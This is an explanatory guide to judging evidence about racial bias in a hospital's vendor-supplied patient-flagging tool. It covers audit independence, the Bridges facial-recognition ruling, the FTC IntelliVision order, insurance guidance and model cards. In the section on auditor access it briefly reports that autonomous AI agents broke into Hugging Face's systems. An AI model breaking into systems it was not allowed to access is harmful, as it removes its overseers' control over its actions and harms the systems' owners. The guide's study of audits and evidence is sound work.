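For reasonable assurance, the reviewer reduces the risk of endorsing a false claim to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the gap in sensitivity was no more than 5 points." For limited assurance, the reviewer does less work, accepts a higher risk and gives a negative conclusion, such as "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the gap was more than 5 points." The negative conclusion is weaker evidence, though a hurried reader may miss the difference. A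 reviewer who does less work is more likely to miss a problem, so a false claim is more likely to receive this conclusion, which lowers its likelihood ratio.

The IAASB also separates engagements by who measures the subject. In a direct engagement, the reviewer measures it. In an attestation engagement, someone else measures it and the reviewer checks the result. The name is confusing here because a vendor's general attestation lacks the evidence and stated criteria that an attestation engagement involves. A hospital that reads "independent attestation" in a brochure should ask to see the criteria and the reviewer's signed conclusion.

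Brundage and colleagues propose a similar scale of four levels for developers of advanced AI. At the lowest level, an outside team works for a few weeks, mostly by querying the system, and accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. They considered this the best existing practice in early 2026, and thought the two highest levels were not yet feasible. Their scale concerns safety and security at a few very large companies, so it does not transfer directly to a test of one hospital tool. It is still a reason to check how long an audit team worked, what it could see and what it took on trust, rather than rely on the word "audit".

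### Independence and access

The usual ranking puts independent evidence above internal evidence, with good reason. In its 2024 report on AI accountability, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, concluded that self-assessments were unlikely to be sufficient. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) argues that organisations may be more forgiving of themselves than an outsider would be, and that other fields have found outside checks necessary. The same chapter acknowledges that insiders have better access to the relevant material, and that their methods were more mature at the time than those of outside evaluators.

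A third-party auditor may still depend on the firm it reviews. The clearest evidence comes from a two-year field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Industrial plants there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The researchers changed the market for some plants so that auditors had an incentive to report accurately. Those auditors reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that were breaking the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution. Software vendors in other countries may behave differently, but the consultancy in the hospital's example has the same arrangement with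 its client as the Gujarat auditors had with theirs.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) say in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that the audited organisation pays for most third-party audits of algorithms. They argue that a reviewer's independence should be graded, not just declared. On their scale, a team reviewing its own work scores 0, a second team under the same management scores 1, and an outside firm paid by the audited organisation scores 2. A reviewer scores 3 only if someone other than the audited organisation appoints and pays them and they have enforceable rights of access. The scale was designed for AI agents that act with little supervision, but these grades concern who reviews the work and who pays them, so they apply just as well to a flagging tool.

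A reviewer's independence depends on whose claim is being checked. If the hospital's analyst tests the vendor's tool, the test is independent of the vendor. But if the hospital shows the same test to the Office for Civil Rights as proof of its own efforts, the test is a self-assessment.

Access can matter as much as money. When autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An employee with full access might have learned more, but readers would have had less reason to trust the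 account.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the task. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models on artificial data and built a second program to estimate each model's gap in average predictions between two groups. Giving a reasonably large version of that program more cases to work from, up to 100, cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Giving it access to the model's inner layers cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. That access helped less because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

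The result reversed when the researchers simulated a dishonest developer, who answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. A program given only the yes-or-no outputs did no better than chance at detecting the swaps, no matter how many cases it had. It did better when it was also given the model's raw scores and inner layers. The models were tiny, with five inputs, and a gap in predictions is simpler to measure than sensitivity, which also requires knowing who was ill. But the contrast suggests that a deployer can measure a gap without access to the model's inner workings, provided it can trust the outputs. Unlike most outside auditors, the hospital can check the outputs by comparing the scores from a test with the scores the same patients received in live use, as long as the version, cut-off and input data match.

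A deployer therefore lacks inside access to the model, but it has access to evidence about the decisions that the vendor may never see, including the patient records, the nurses' notes and the log of who was flagged. People who challenge a tool in court often have neither kind of access. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe how a claimant in an American employment case may have to prove that a less discriminatory alternative existed, without having the model, the training data or the computing power to build one.

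Researchers disagree about the least access that makes an audit worthwhile. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, set the minimum at query access, because a system's answers are concrete evidence about that specific system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors should also see the model's inner workings, code, documentation and internal test results, which help them aim tests at likely faults. It also argues that readers cannot interpret an audit properly unless they know what access the auditors had and what methods they used.

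Without that information, an audit can be merely for show. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) cites the term "audit-washing", which Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu coined in 2023 for the use of weak audit criteria to misrepresent a system. NTIA says an audit should, at a minimum, be able to validate claims about a system's performance and limits.

The hospital can make its test somewhat independent without giving up access. Its analyst runs the test but reports to the clinical safety committee, not to the team that bought the tool. Someone from another hospital then repeats the work on a sample of the records, which auditors call reperformance.

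An authentic record can still mislead readers about how much it covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a web-checking service that stopped reading each page at a fixed size, so its records of the longest pages were unaltered but covered only the opening part. They recommend that every important record state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what it left out and why. A vendor's export of "all scores" could likewise be authentic but omit patients whose records contained too little data to score. The hospital counts those patients as unflagged, so it needs their names too.

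## Why a vendor's general assurance is weak evidence

The consultancy's report at least described a test. The hospital's contract for the flagging tool has only one sentence about bias, in which the vendor states that its models are "fair and free of bias". This should hardly change the committee's mind, although a purchasing manager may give it some weight because the vendor knows the product better than anybody and has put its name to the claim. The assurance is weak evidence for four reasons, and a fuller reply from the vendor would address only some of them.

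The vendor's assurance does not name a risk, whereas the hospital's claim is about the share of high-need Black patients that version 3.2 flags. The vendor may have meant that the model does not take race as an input, that men and women get the same average score, or that its engineers did not intend to discriminate. Any of these could be true of a tool that flags 60% of high-need white patients and 45% of high-need Black patients. Because nobody can tell which the vendor meant, no result from the hospital's wards would clearly prove the assurance false.

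Even if the vendor writes back that it meant exactly the hospital's claim, the hospital has a clear statement but no test to support it. A test has a date, a number of patients and a result that others could try to reproduce. Without these, the hospital can't judge whether the sample was large enough or whether the tool could have failed the test.

The vendor also earns money if the hospital believes its assurance, even if the person who wrote it was sincere. An outside tester would reduce this problem to the extent that they were financially independent of the vendor.

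Even a scrupulous vendor that tested carefully does not know the hospital's patients, the cut-off the hospital chose, or that the hospital's nurses phone only during working hours. The vendor can describe how the tool behaved elsewhere, but the hospital has to find out whether the same holds on its own wards.

Hiring software gives some idea of how common such claims are. In 2020 Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the practices and public claims of 18 vendors that sell tests for screening job applicants. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, reports that the review found wide variation in how vendors validated their tests and how much attention they paid to unequal results. It adds that Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues, also in 2020, found gaps between vendors' claims about discrimination and the evidence they gave. *Invisible Filters* (2025) summarises the 18-vendor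 review more harshly, saying that vendors often disclosed no meaningful technical documentation and defined bias vaguely or inconsistently. According to *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), the available evidence was not comparable between vendors, so an employer could not have used it to choose the fairer of two products. These findings are six years old, and some vendors may have run tests they didn't publish, but unpublished tests don't help a buyer who asks only for the public claim.

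### What the sentence is worth in numbers

Call a tool sound if its gap is within the hospital's limit, and faulty if it is not. Suppose that before reading anything the committee puts the chance that the tool is sound at 70%. Suppose too that 95% of vendors with sound tools assert that they are unbiased, and that 85% of vendors with faulty tools do the same. The hospital could instead run a local test on its own patients, which 90% of sound tools and 20% of faulty ones would pass. All these figures are invented. Applied to 1,000 tools, they come out like this:

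| What the hospital learns | Sound tools (of 700) | Faulty tools (of 300) | Chance that the tool is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor asserts "unbiased" | 665 | 255 | 72% |
| The vendor does not assert it | 35 | 45 | 44% |
| The tool passes the local test | 630 | 60 | 91% |
| The tool fails the local test | 70 | 240 | 23% |

The vendor's assertion raises the committee's confidence that a tool is not faulty from 70% to 72%, because vendors make the same assertion about 255 of the 300 faulty tools. A pass in the local test raises it from 70% to 91%, because 240 of the 300 fail that test. The likelihood ratio is 1.1 for the assertion and 4.5 for the test.

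The committee would learn more from a vendor's silence than from its assertion, since silence lowers the chance to 44%, but only 80 vendors in 1,000 stay silent.

The 85% figure may be too cynical. If only half of the vendors with faulty tools were willing to make the claim, it would raise the chance to 82%, which is a useful increase. For the assurance to be as informative as the local test, about four in five of those vendors would have to decline to make it. To do so, they would need to know about their own gap and expect some harm from denying it. A vendor that has never compared its results by group wouldn't know about the gap, and vendors are unlikely to expect harm from a claim that uses an undefined word like "fair".

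### The police force that relied on its vendor

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered a deployer that had little more than a vendor's account to go on. From 2017, South Wales Police scanned faces at public events using NeoFace Watch, facial-recognition software made by NEC. The software compared each face with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people, and raised an alert if the similarity score for a pair exceeded a threshold. An officer then compared the two images and decided whether colleagues nearby should approach the person. The cameras may have scanned 500,000 faces over about 50 deployments.

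Edward Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner in Cardiff who said the cameras had filmed him twice, challenged the practice under the public sector equality duty, among other grounds. This duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires British public bodies to have due regard to equality. The lower court saw "an air of unreality" in this argument. It had no firm evidence that the software discriminated, and it thought the force had no particular reason to suspect that it might.

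The Court of Appeal disagreed. The judges accepted that the duty concerns process, not outcome, and "does not require the impossible", but held that a public body must take reasonable steps to find out what it does not yet know about a policy's effects by race and sex. They also accepted that nobody had shown this software to be biased, but wrote that relying on that lack of evidence was "to put the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to stop an authority from overlooking information it ought to have.

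The lower court had been impressed by the "human failsafe", which meant that the software alone could never send an officer to stop anyone. The appeal judges held that this did not discharge the duty. People also make mistakes, especially in identifying strangers, which is why juries in criminal trials hear a warning about it. The failsafe also did not address the complaint that the force had gathered no information of its own about possible bias in the software.

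The force did have some figures. Police Constable Dominic Edgell had reviewed the alerts from deployments after the 2017 Champions League final and up to June 2018.

| | Alerts | True matches | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 (34%) | 124 (66%) |
| Women | 102 | 18 (18%) | 84 (82%) |
| Everyone | 290 | 82 (28%) | 208 (72%) |

A larger share of the women's alerts were false. Edgell noted that many of these involved mainly two people whose features were so generic that the software matched them unusually often. He classed 98% of the true matches and 98.5% of the false ones as "white north European". He concluded that he had "seen no bias based on either gender or ethnicity".

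The judges replied that Edgell had the wrong set of statistics. He knew who had set off an alert, but not who had walked past without setting one off, and that missing count could change the answer. His 98.5% leaves about three false matches for people outside the "white north European" group, against 205 inside it. If the cameras had scanned 100,000 people, including 1,500 from outside the group, both groups would have had a false match about once in every 500 people. With only 500 from outside the group, those people would have been nearly three times as likely as the others to set off a false alert. With 6,000, they would have been about a quarter as likely. Edgell's figures are consistent with all three cases. His table has the same gap. If half the passers-by were women, a woman was less likely than a man to trigger a false alert, even though a larger share of the women's alerts were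 wrong.

The force said it could not obtain the missing count because the system immediately deleted unmatched faces to protect people's privacy. The judges accepted this, but said that the software might still have an inbuilt bias and that somebody needed to test for it. They added that Edgell was not an expert on the software's technical side. A trial on people whose sex and ethnicity the tester already knows would supply the missing count without storing any passer-by's face.

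The remaining evidence came from the vendor. Paul Roberts, who was in charge of facial-recognition products at an NEC subsidiary, said in a witness statement that the images used to train the software contained "roughly equal quantities of male and female faces". He said they also covered a wide spectrum of ethnicities, from sources in several regions of the world, and that NEC took great care over this as "a socially responsible major corporation". But he said he could not release the exact make-up, scale and sources of the data because they were commercially sensitive.

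This statement is more specific than "free of bias", and it addresses a known cause of unequal errors. But it describes the training data and doesn't report the software's error rates. Software trained on equal numbers of men and women can still make more mistakes with one group, and Roberts gave no proportions for ethnicity. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University who gave evidence for Bridges, said that the statement was not enough to establish that the software was unbiased, which would require a thorough evaluation of the training data. He acknowledged that without those data he could not say that it was biased either.

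The judges decided the point on what the force had done, without choosing between the two experts or finding the software biased. The force had obtained Roberts's statement only to answer the lawsuit, in November 2018, about 19 months after the trial of the cameras began. It had never checked for itself, or had anyone independent check, whether the software had an unacceptable racial or sex bias. NEC's wish to protect its secrets might be understandable, but it did not enable a public authority to discharge "its own, non-delegable, duty". The fact that the project was a trial did not help the force either, because the judges thought that a trial is, if anything, when an authority most needs information about bias. They declared that the force had failed to comply with the equality duty, and both sides agreed that a declaration was the only remedy required.

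The ruling concerns a duty on British public bodies, so it doesn't bind an American hospital or a private employer. But its reasoning applies wherever the law requires the deployer to make its own effort, as paragraph (c) of the American health-care rule does.

### The same software at two settings

The two forces that used NeoFace later obtained the test that South Wales had lacked. According to the National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's national measurement institute, London's Metropolitan Police won government funding in August 2021 to test facial recognition for accuracy and "equitability" in operational conditions, and the laboratory got the contract to test it for both forces at the end of that year. The police already knew from American government tests that the algorithm performed well in general, but they wanted to know how it performed in their own use (Science & Technology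 in Policing, *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, 2023).

The answer depended on the threshold. At a setting of 0.6, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between demographic groups. At 0.58 and below, ID Tech Wire reports, Black subjects were more likely than Asian or white subjects to get a false match. A laboratory scientist told a parliamentary committee that he believed the police did not use the lower settings, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Vendors usually suggest a threshold, but most systems let the customer change it. A vendor therefore cannot accurately say whether such a product is biased without knowing the customer's setting.

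ID Tech Wire concluded that the higher setting completely eliminated the possibility of bias, which goes too far because a test can miss a small difference. The result also covers only the software, not police decisions such as where to park the van. Computer Weekly notes that the forces themselves commissioned the research, and reports that civil-society groups still expect the police to use the technology in a discriminatory way. In November 2026 the government announced in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that it would legislate for police use of such tools and create an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

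### "Zero gender or racial bias"

The Federal Trade Commission's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* shows what the American consumer-protection agency found, or failed to find, behind an especially confident assurance. IntelliVision, a Californian company, sells facial-recognition software to manufacturers and large users. Its software went into home-security products that open when they recognise a registered face. Between late 2018 and early 2024, its website advertised "zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces".

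The Commission alleged that IntelliVision had no testing to support this. It had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of the same pictures, which could raise the figure without adding new faces. IntelliVision had also submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The published results indicated that its error rates differed by sex and by region of birth. A manufacturer choosing a supplier could have found these results on a public website while IntelliVision was still advertising zero bias.

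IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's order, the company may not claim that its facial recognition is effective, accurate or free of bias unless it has, and relies on, "competent and reliable testing" when it makes the claim. The testing must draw on the expertise of professionals in the field and use methods they generally accept as giving accurate and reliable results. Qualified people must conduct and evaluate it objectively.

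The company must also record the dates, methods and results of every test, the source and number of both the images and the different people in them, and any technique used to alter the images. Counting people separately from images would expose the kind of inflation the Commission alleged. The company must also record any information the testers collected on demographics or skin tone, and anything that "calls into question or contradicts the results". The order does not require IntelliVision to show these records to customers, so a customer has to ask for them.

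The commissioners approved the settlement unanimously but did not settle what "bias" means. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that unequal error rates are not necessarily the only or best definition, and that others might look at the developers' intentions or diligence. But because IntelliVision used the word without defining it, he reasoned, the company had to substantiate every reasonable reading, including equal rates of false positives and false negatives. On this view, an advertiser has more to prove when its claim is vague, but a hospital that files a vague assurance as evidence has nothing definite to rely on.

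The FTC made the order final after receiving no public comments. Digital Policy Alert's *FTC investigation into IntelliVision regarding alleged bias* dates this to 13 January 2025 and lists the order as in force. Because the case was about deceptive advertising, the Commission did not have to show that anyone had suffered discrimination. The order binds only one company, but a deployer can still use its definition of testing in a purchase contract.

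### What New York expects of insurers

The most direct official statement on vendor assurances comes from insurance regulation. On 11 July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services adopted Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which covers AI systems and outside consumer data that insurers use to decide whom to cover and what to charge. According to *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024), insurers may not determine compliance by relying solely on a vendor's assurance or on the proprietary nature of its product. Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024) gives the same interpretation. The January 2024 draft already contained the warning against relying solely on a vendor's word. Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024) reports that the department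 declined to change its vendor oversight requirements during the consultation, calling them consistent with its long-standing approach.

The word "solely" means that a vendor's evidence can still play some role, but the insurer must add a three-step assessment. For example, a life insurer might buy a score based on applicants' shopping records.

1. The insurer checks whether using the score has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group or on similarly situated customers. It finds that Black applicants pay 12% more than white applicants of the same age and health. Had it found no such effect, it could have stopped here.
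2. It asks whether there is a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. The score does predict deaths, so the insurer has one to offer. Without one, it would have to change how it uses the score and return to the first step.
3. It searches for a less discriminatory method that would still reasonably meet its business needs, and documents the search. Leaving out late payments on store cards cuts the difference to 4% and barely affects accuracy. The insurer should make the change and begin again at the first step.

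If the search had found nothing, the insurer could have continued using the score, but would have had to keep managing the risk and repeat the search at least once a year. The assessment should take place before launch, regularly afterwards, and whenever the data or the system changes materially. The letter sets no numerical limit for an acceptable difference. An insurer need not collect new data on race, and may use accepted statistical methods to infer group membership, for instance from surnames and addresses.

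An insurer cannot complete any of these steps by relying on a vendor's assertion. The first requires data on the insurer's own customers and prices. The third usually requires the vendor's help, because the insurer can't take store-card payments out of a model it didn't build. The letter therefore recommends contract terms that let the insurer audit the vendor or receive reports from qualified auditors, and that require the vendor to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. It recommends these terms "where appropriate and available", which allows for vendors who won't agree to them.

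The letter is guidance on existing law and creates no new offence, although Debevoise notes that courts have tended to give the department's interpretations some deference. Alston & Bird's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Final Guidance to Insurers* (2024) pointed out that the letter set no date for compliance. But the insurer remains responsible for complying with anti-discrimination law "at all times", in the paraphrase of National Law Review's *Insurers in the Crosshairs, Part II* (2024).

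### The case for relying on the vendor

All this is a lot to ask of organisations that bought software because they could not build it. A vendor may have results from dozens of customers and staff whose job is to measure error rates. A small clinic might have only 30 high-need Black patients. Each one changes the measured sensitivity by more than three percentage points, so the clinic can't tell a gap of 5 points from chance. A vendor with 40 customers of that size could look at 1,200 such patients. The clinic may also have a dozen tools and no analyst, and the judges in *Bridges* gave little weight to an officer who did his own calculations without the relevant expertise.

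Regulators recognise some of this. In a January 2025 letter, the US health department expected less of a small practice than of a large hospital, and the body that decided a Dutch dispute over exam software excused a deployer for relying on its vendor.

These are good reasons to use what vendors know, but much weaker reasons to accept an assurance without results. A vendor's data help the clinic only if someone has analysed them by group and shown the clinic the findings, and a vendor with results from 1,200 patients can send those results.

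Deployers can also share the cost of testing, as British policing has begun to do. The National Physical Laboratory has tested another vendor's live facial recognition system with the method and dataset it used for NeoFace, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*. A small force that could not run such a trial itself can use the results to compare the products, but it still has to check that the laboratory tested the threshold it uses. Hospitals that use the same flagging tool could similarly pool their patient data to test it.

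The strongest argument for trusting a vendor's assurance is that a contract can make a false one expensive. A warranty is a promise that a fact is true, with a remedy if it is false. Suppose the flagging tool's vendor must refund a year's fees if the hospital measures a gap of more than 5 points. Perhaps 80% of vendors with sound tools would sign, and 30% of those with faulty ones. Of the 1,000 tools, 560 sound and 90 faulty ones would then have a signed warranty, so a signature would raise the chance that a tool is sound from 70% to 86%, nearly as high as the local test does.

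The improvement comes entirely from vendors who decline to sign because they know or suspect that they have a gap. A vendor may still sign if it has never looked for a gap, expects nobody to check, or has its liability capped below its profit on the sale. The warranty therefore has to repeat the hospital's claim, including the group, measure and limit, and the hospital needs the right and the means to measure the gap. A promise that the product is "free of bias" would make a poor warranty, because the two sides could argue for years about what counts as a breach. The order against IntelliVision works in much the same way. The FTC noted when it announced the settlement that each violation can cost the company up to $51,744, so a claim of unbiased performance from IntelliVision now deserves more weight than it did in 2023.

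Even a well-drafted warranty only entitles the buyer to money. If a hospital's tool proves biased, the refund goes to the hospital, not to the patients who missed extra care, and the warranty does not transfer the hospital's legal duty to the vendor. An insurer or police force with a signed assurance still has to show what it did itself to check for bias.

### What to request instead

The hospital can replace "Is your tool unbiased?" with requests whose answers it can check. It has the most leverage before it signs or renews the contract.

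| Request | What the hospital asks the vendor for | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Results by group | The numbers of high-need Black and white patients in the test, and how many of each the tool flagged at the hospital's cut-off | The hospital can work out the gap and how uncertain it is |
| Test data | Where and when the patients received care, how the vendor decided who had high need, and whom it left out | The hospital can judge whether the patients resemble its own |
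| Version | The version and settings tested, and a list of changes since | The hospital can tell whether the result applies to version 3.2 |
| Audit rights | Permission to test the tool and show the results to regulators, copies of any outside audits, and help with official inquiries | The licence can't be used to block a test |
| Notice of changes | Thirty days' written warning before the vendor retrains the model or alters a setting, with new results by group | The hospital can repeat its own test before the change reaches patients |

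The hospital should first ask how many patients each percentage is based on, because a sensitivity of 72% could come from 60 patients or from 6,000. It should also ask for every test the vendor has run on the question, including those with unfavourable results, and can copy the wording of the IntelliVision order for this.

A vendor may object that the answers would expose trade secrets. That may be true of the training data or the model's inner workings, but a competitor seems much less likely to learn a secret from the number of Black patients in a test and the number flagged. A vendor that is still worried can disclose the figures under a confidentiality agreement, as long as the agreement lets the hospital pass them to a regulator.

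Buyers can easily forget to ask for notice of changes, because at purchase they are thinking about the current version. Many tools run on the vendor's computers, so the vendor can update them without involving the hospital. NEC typically released a new version of its algorithm every year, with additional training, so a test of one year's version would not have shown how the next one behaved.

Some vendors will refuse, and a small hospital may have no other supplier. It should then keep the refusal on file, with the date and the reason given, and put more work into its own test if the licence allows one.

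## Reading a model card and the studies behind it

The vendor of the flagging tool might answer the hospital's requests with a four-page model card and a paper from a medical journal. Both are better evidence than an assurance that the tool is "fair and free of bias" because they contain results that somebody could check. The hospital still has to find out which of those results concern high-need Black patients, which version of the tool they come from, and what cut-off the testers used.

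### What a card contains

A team led by Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, proposed model cards in 2019. Their design had nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors such as demographic groups, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. According to the *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, a guide from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, Mitchell and colleagues wanted the sections on testing to give performance measures and decision thresholds, describe the test datasets, and report results for both single groups and combinations of groups. Combinations matter because a tool could perform equally well for Black and white patients overall, and for men and women overall, but poorly for Black women.

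For clinical software, US regulators turned the idea into the 31 compulsory "source attributes". The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the rule behind them the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health-technology association, the attributes include the tool's use of demographic data, its output and its out-of-scope uses, and users had to be able to read them in plain language.

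An invented card for the flagging tool, with fields of this kind, might look like this:

| Field | The vendor's entry | What follows for the risk to Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Helping care teams find adults who may need extra care | This matches the hospital's use |
| Out-of-scope use | Children, and patients with less than a year of records | The tool will not score some of the patients in the hospital's claim |
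| Inputs | Age, sex, diagnoses, past visits, laboratory results; not race | The tool does not use race directly, but past visits can still produce a racial gap |
| Predicted outcome | Unplanned hospital admission within a year | The hospital defines high need differently |
| Training data | 410,000 adults at eleven hospitals, 9% of them Black | The vendor had data on Black patients, but this entry gives no error rates |
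| Fairness process | "Our team reviewed the model for bias during development" | There is no measure or result to check |
| Results by group | Version 3.2, cut-off 70: flagged 210 of 300 Black patients and 1,425 of 1,900 white patients who were later admitted | Sensitivity was 70% for Black patients and 75% for white patients |
| Updates | The vendor retrains the model every year | These results will soon describe an old version |

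Only the results by group directly address the hospital's claim, and they show a gap exactly at the 5-point limit. Because the test included only 300 Black patients, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 10 points.

Counting the patients covered by the out-of-scope entry widens the gap. The vendor left patients whom the tool cannot score out of its test, but the hospital counts them as unflagged. If 10% of high-need Black patients and 4% of high-need white patients have less than a year of records, the tool would flag 63% of all high-need Black patients and 72% of all high-need white patients. The gap would be 9 points, even though every number on the card is correct.

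A stated limit also affects who is to blame if something goes wrong. Partnership on AI notes that disclosing a model's limitations could give its developer "some liability cushion" against misuse by others. A hospital that receives this card and uses the tool on children anyway would find it hard to blame the vendor.

The entry on the fairness process is the closest to a general attestation. Real vendors' documents describe their processes more fully, but with a similar weakness. Epic (2025), a large American supplier of health-record software, says it "may use" certain checks on its high-risk predictive tools, including validation by clinical experts from its own staff and its customers. A buyer can't tell from this which checks Epic ran on a particular tool, or what the results were. Epic also supplies software that lets health systems test a tool on their own data, which is more useful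 to a deployer.

### How often the results by group are missing

Many cards are much less informative than the invented one. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 60% covered out-of-scope uses. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared 26 guidelines on AI ethics with ten actual cards and three earlier quantitative studies of cards. Developers mostly described their models' capabilities and reliability, and overlooked fairness. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a larger analysis that found sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

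Developers write most of these cards for other developers, so the cards are only a rough guide to what a hospital will receive. Evidence from medicine is more relevant but no more encouraging. In 2022, the documents for 12 widely used Epic models covered a median of 39% of the applicable items in published reporting guidelines. At least half lacked items on fairness, such as results by race or sex.

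A regulator reviews medical devices, but the public documents about them have similar gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reviewed the decision summaries that the US Food and Drug Administration publishes. The summary did not report the demographic make-up of the study population for 95.5% of devices, or a bias assessment for 91.3%. Reporting is somewhat better for more recent devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5% of summaries reported race or ethnicity among the 168 devices the agency authorised in 2024. These figures show who took part in a study, but not how well the device worked for each group.

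*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* looked at 20 products approved in Japan and found no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any of them. Three had results by make of scanner, including a tool for finding lung nodules with a sensitivity of 65% on GE machines and 69% on Canon machines. Manufacturers can evidently break down their results when they think a difference matters to the customer.

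A vendor may have run a test even if the result isn't published. The American reviewers point out that a public summary may omit material that the company gave the regulator, so a hospital should ask the vendor before recording that no test exists. If a card gives results by sex and age but not by race, the vendor may have lacked data on race or left out results it disliked, and the hospital can't tell which from the card.

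### The end of the compulsory clinical card

American hospitals will soon lose their legal guarantee of getting a model card, even an incomplete one. ONC, the federal health-technology office, proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria for health-record software. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the final rule removes only 14 and revises seven. But the rule still abolishes the model-card requirement. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) had compared the cards to nutrition labels in a letter about the proposal. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers will no longer have to keep the information on the cards up to date.

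Before ONC's rule takes effect on 28 December, a hospital can save a dated copy of each card with the tool's version number. For later purchases, Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring the same 31 attributes in the contract and again with every model update. Keeping the old list also helps readers compare products, which is why Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues argue for a consistent format in *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*. If every vendor designs its own card, a hospital choosing between two tools may find results by race on one and by age on the other.

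*SDOH Data as Health Care Data* notes that the old rule gave users information but left healthcare providers to evaluate it. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports on a study which found that many American hospitals do not evaluate their predictive models locally for accuracy, and that fewer check for bias than for accuracy. Hospitals that did these checks had more often built their models themselves than taken them from their health-record vendor. A hospital that bought its tool is therefore more likely to have only the vendor's documents.

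### What peer review adds

The flagging tool's card cites a peer-reviewed paper, which means other researchers assessed the manuscript before a journal decided to publish it. This is a reason to give the paper more weight. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools, anti-discrimination compliance* (2025), a law-firm note, advises hospitals to evaluate decision tools as they would medical literature, by considering the underlying evidence and whether it was peer-reviewed.

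Peer reviewers mainly examine methods and reporting. They might notice that the researchers chose and tested a tool's cut-off on the same patients, which makes the tool look better than it is. They can also ask for results by race if the manuscript has none. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting checklist for prediction-model studies, supports such a request because it includes performance in key demographic groups. A paper with a serious flaw is less likely to pass review, so a favourable result is somewhat stronger evidence in a reviewed paper than in a brochure.

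However, reviewers seldom rerun the model. With a commercial tool they usually can't, because they don't have access to the vendor's software or the study hospital's patient records. They probably wouldn't notice if the researchers had recorded the wrong version number, and they don't see an unfavourable study that the vendor decided not to submit. They also can't judge whether the result applies to a hospital that buys the tool two years later, because they know nothing about that hospital.

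Vendors rarely submit model cards for peer review. If a card gives six results and cites a paper for one of them, outside researchers have probably reviewed only that one. The hospital should find that result in the paper and check that the numbers match.

Many published studies also omit results by demographic group. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* collected 545 validation studies of AI products for radiology. Of these, 392 reported the number of patients by age, sex or ethnicity, but only 83 reported the product's performance for any such group. 77 studies, or 14%, reported both. A study that compared only men and women would count towards the 14%, so the share with results by race or ethnicity is probably lower.

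Suppose the paper cited on the flagging tool's card reports a sensitivity of 81% and "no significant difference between groups". The hospital can check in a few minutes whether these findings support its claim.

Reading a study starts with finding out which version the researchers tested. If the methods section doesn't give it, the dates may help. The journal received the manuscript in March 2024 and the vendor released version 3.2 in June 2025, so the researchers must have tested an older version. The hospital should not record the 81% in its file as a result for version 3.2.

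Next it looks at the use the study tested. The researchers asked whether the score could help pharmacists choose patients for a medication review, and counted a flag as correct if the patient was taking ten or more medicines. That is a different decision with a different definition of need. A tool could be equally good at finding people on many medicines across racial groups and still miss Black patients whose illnesses nobody has treated.

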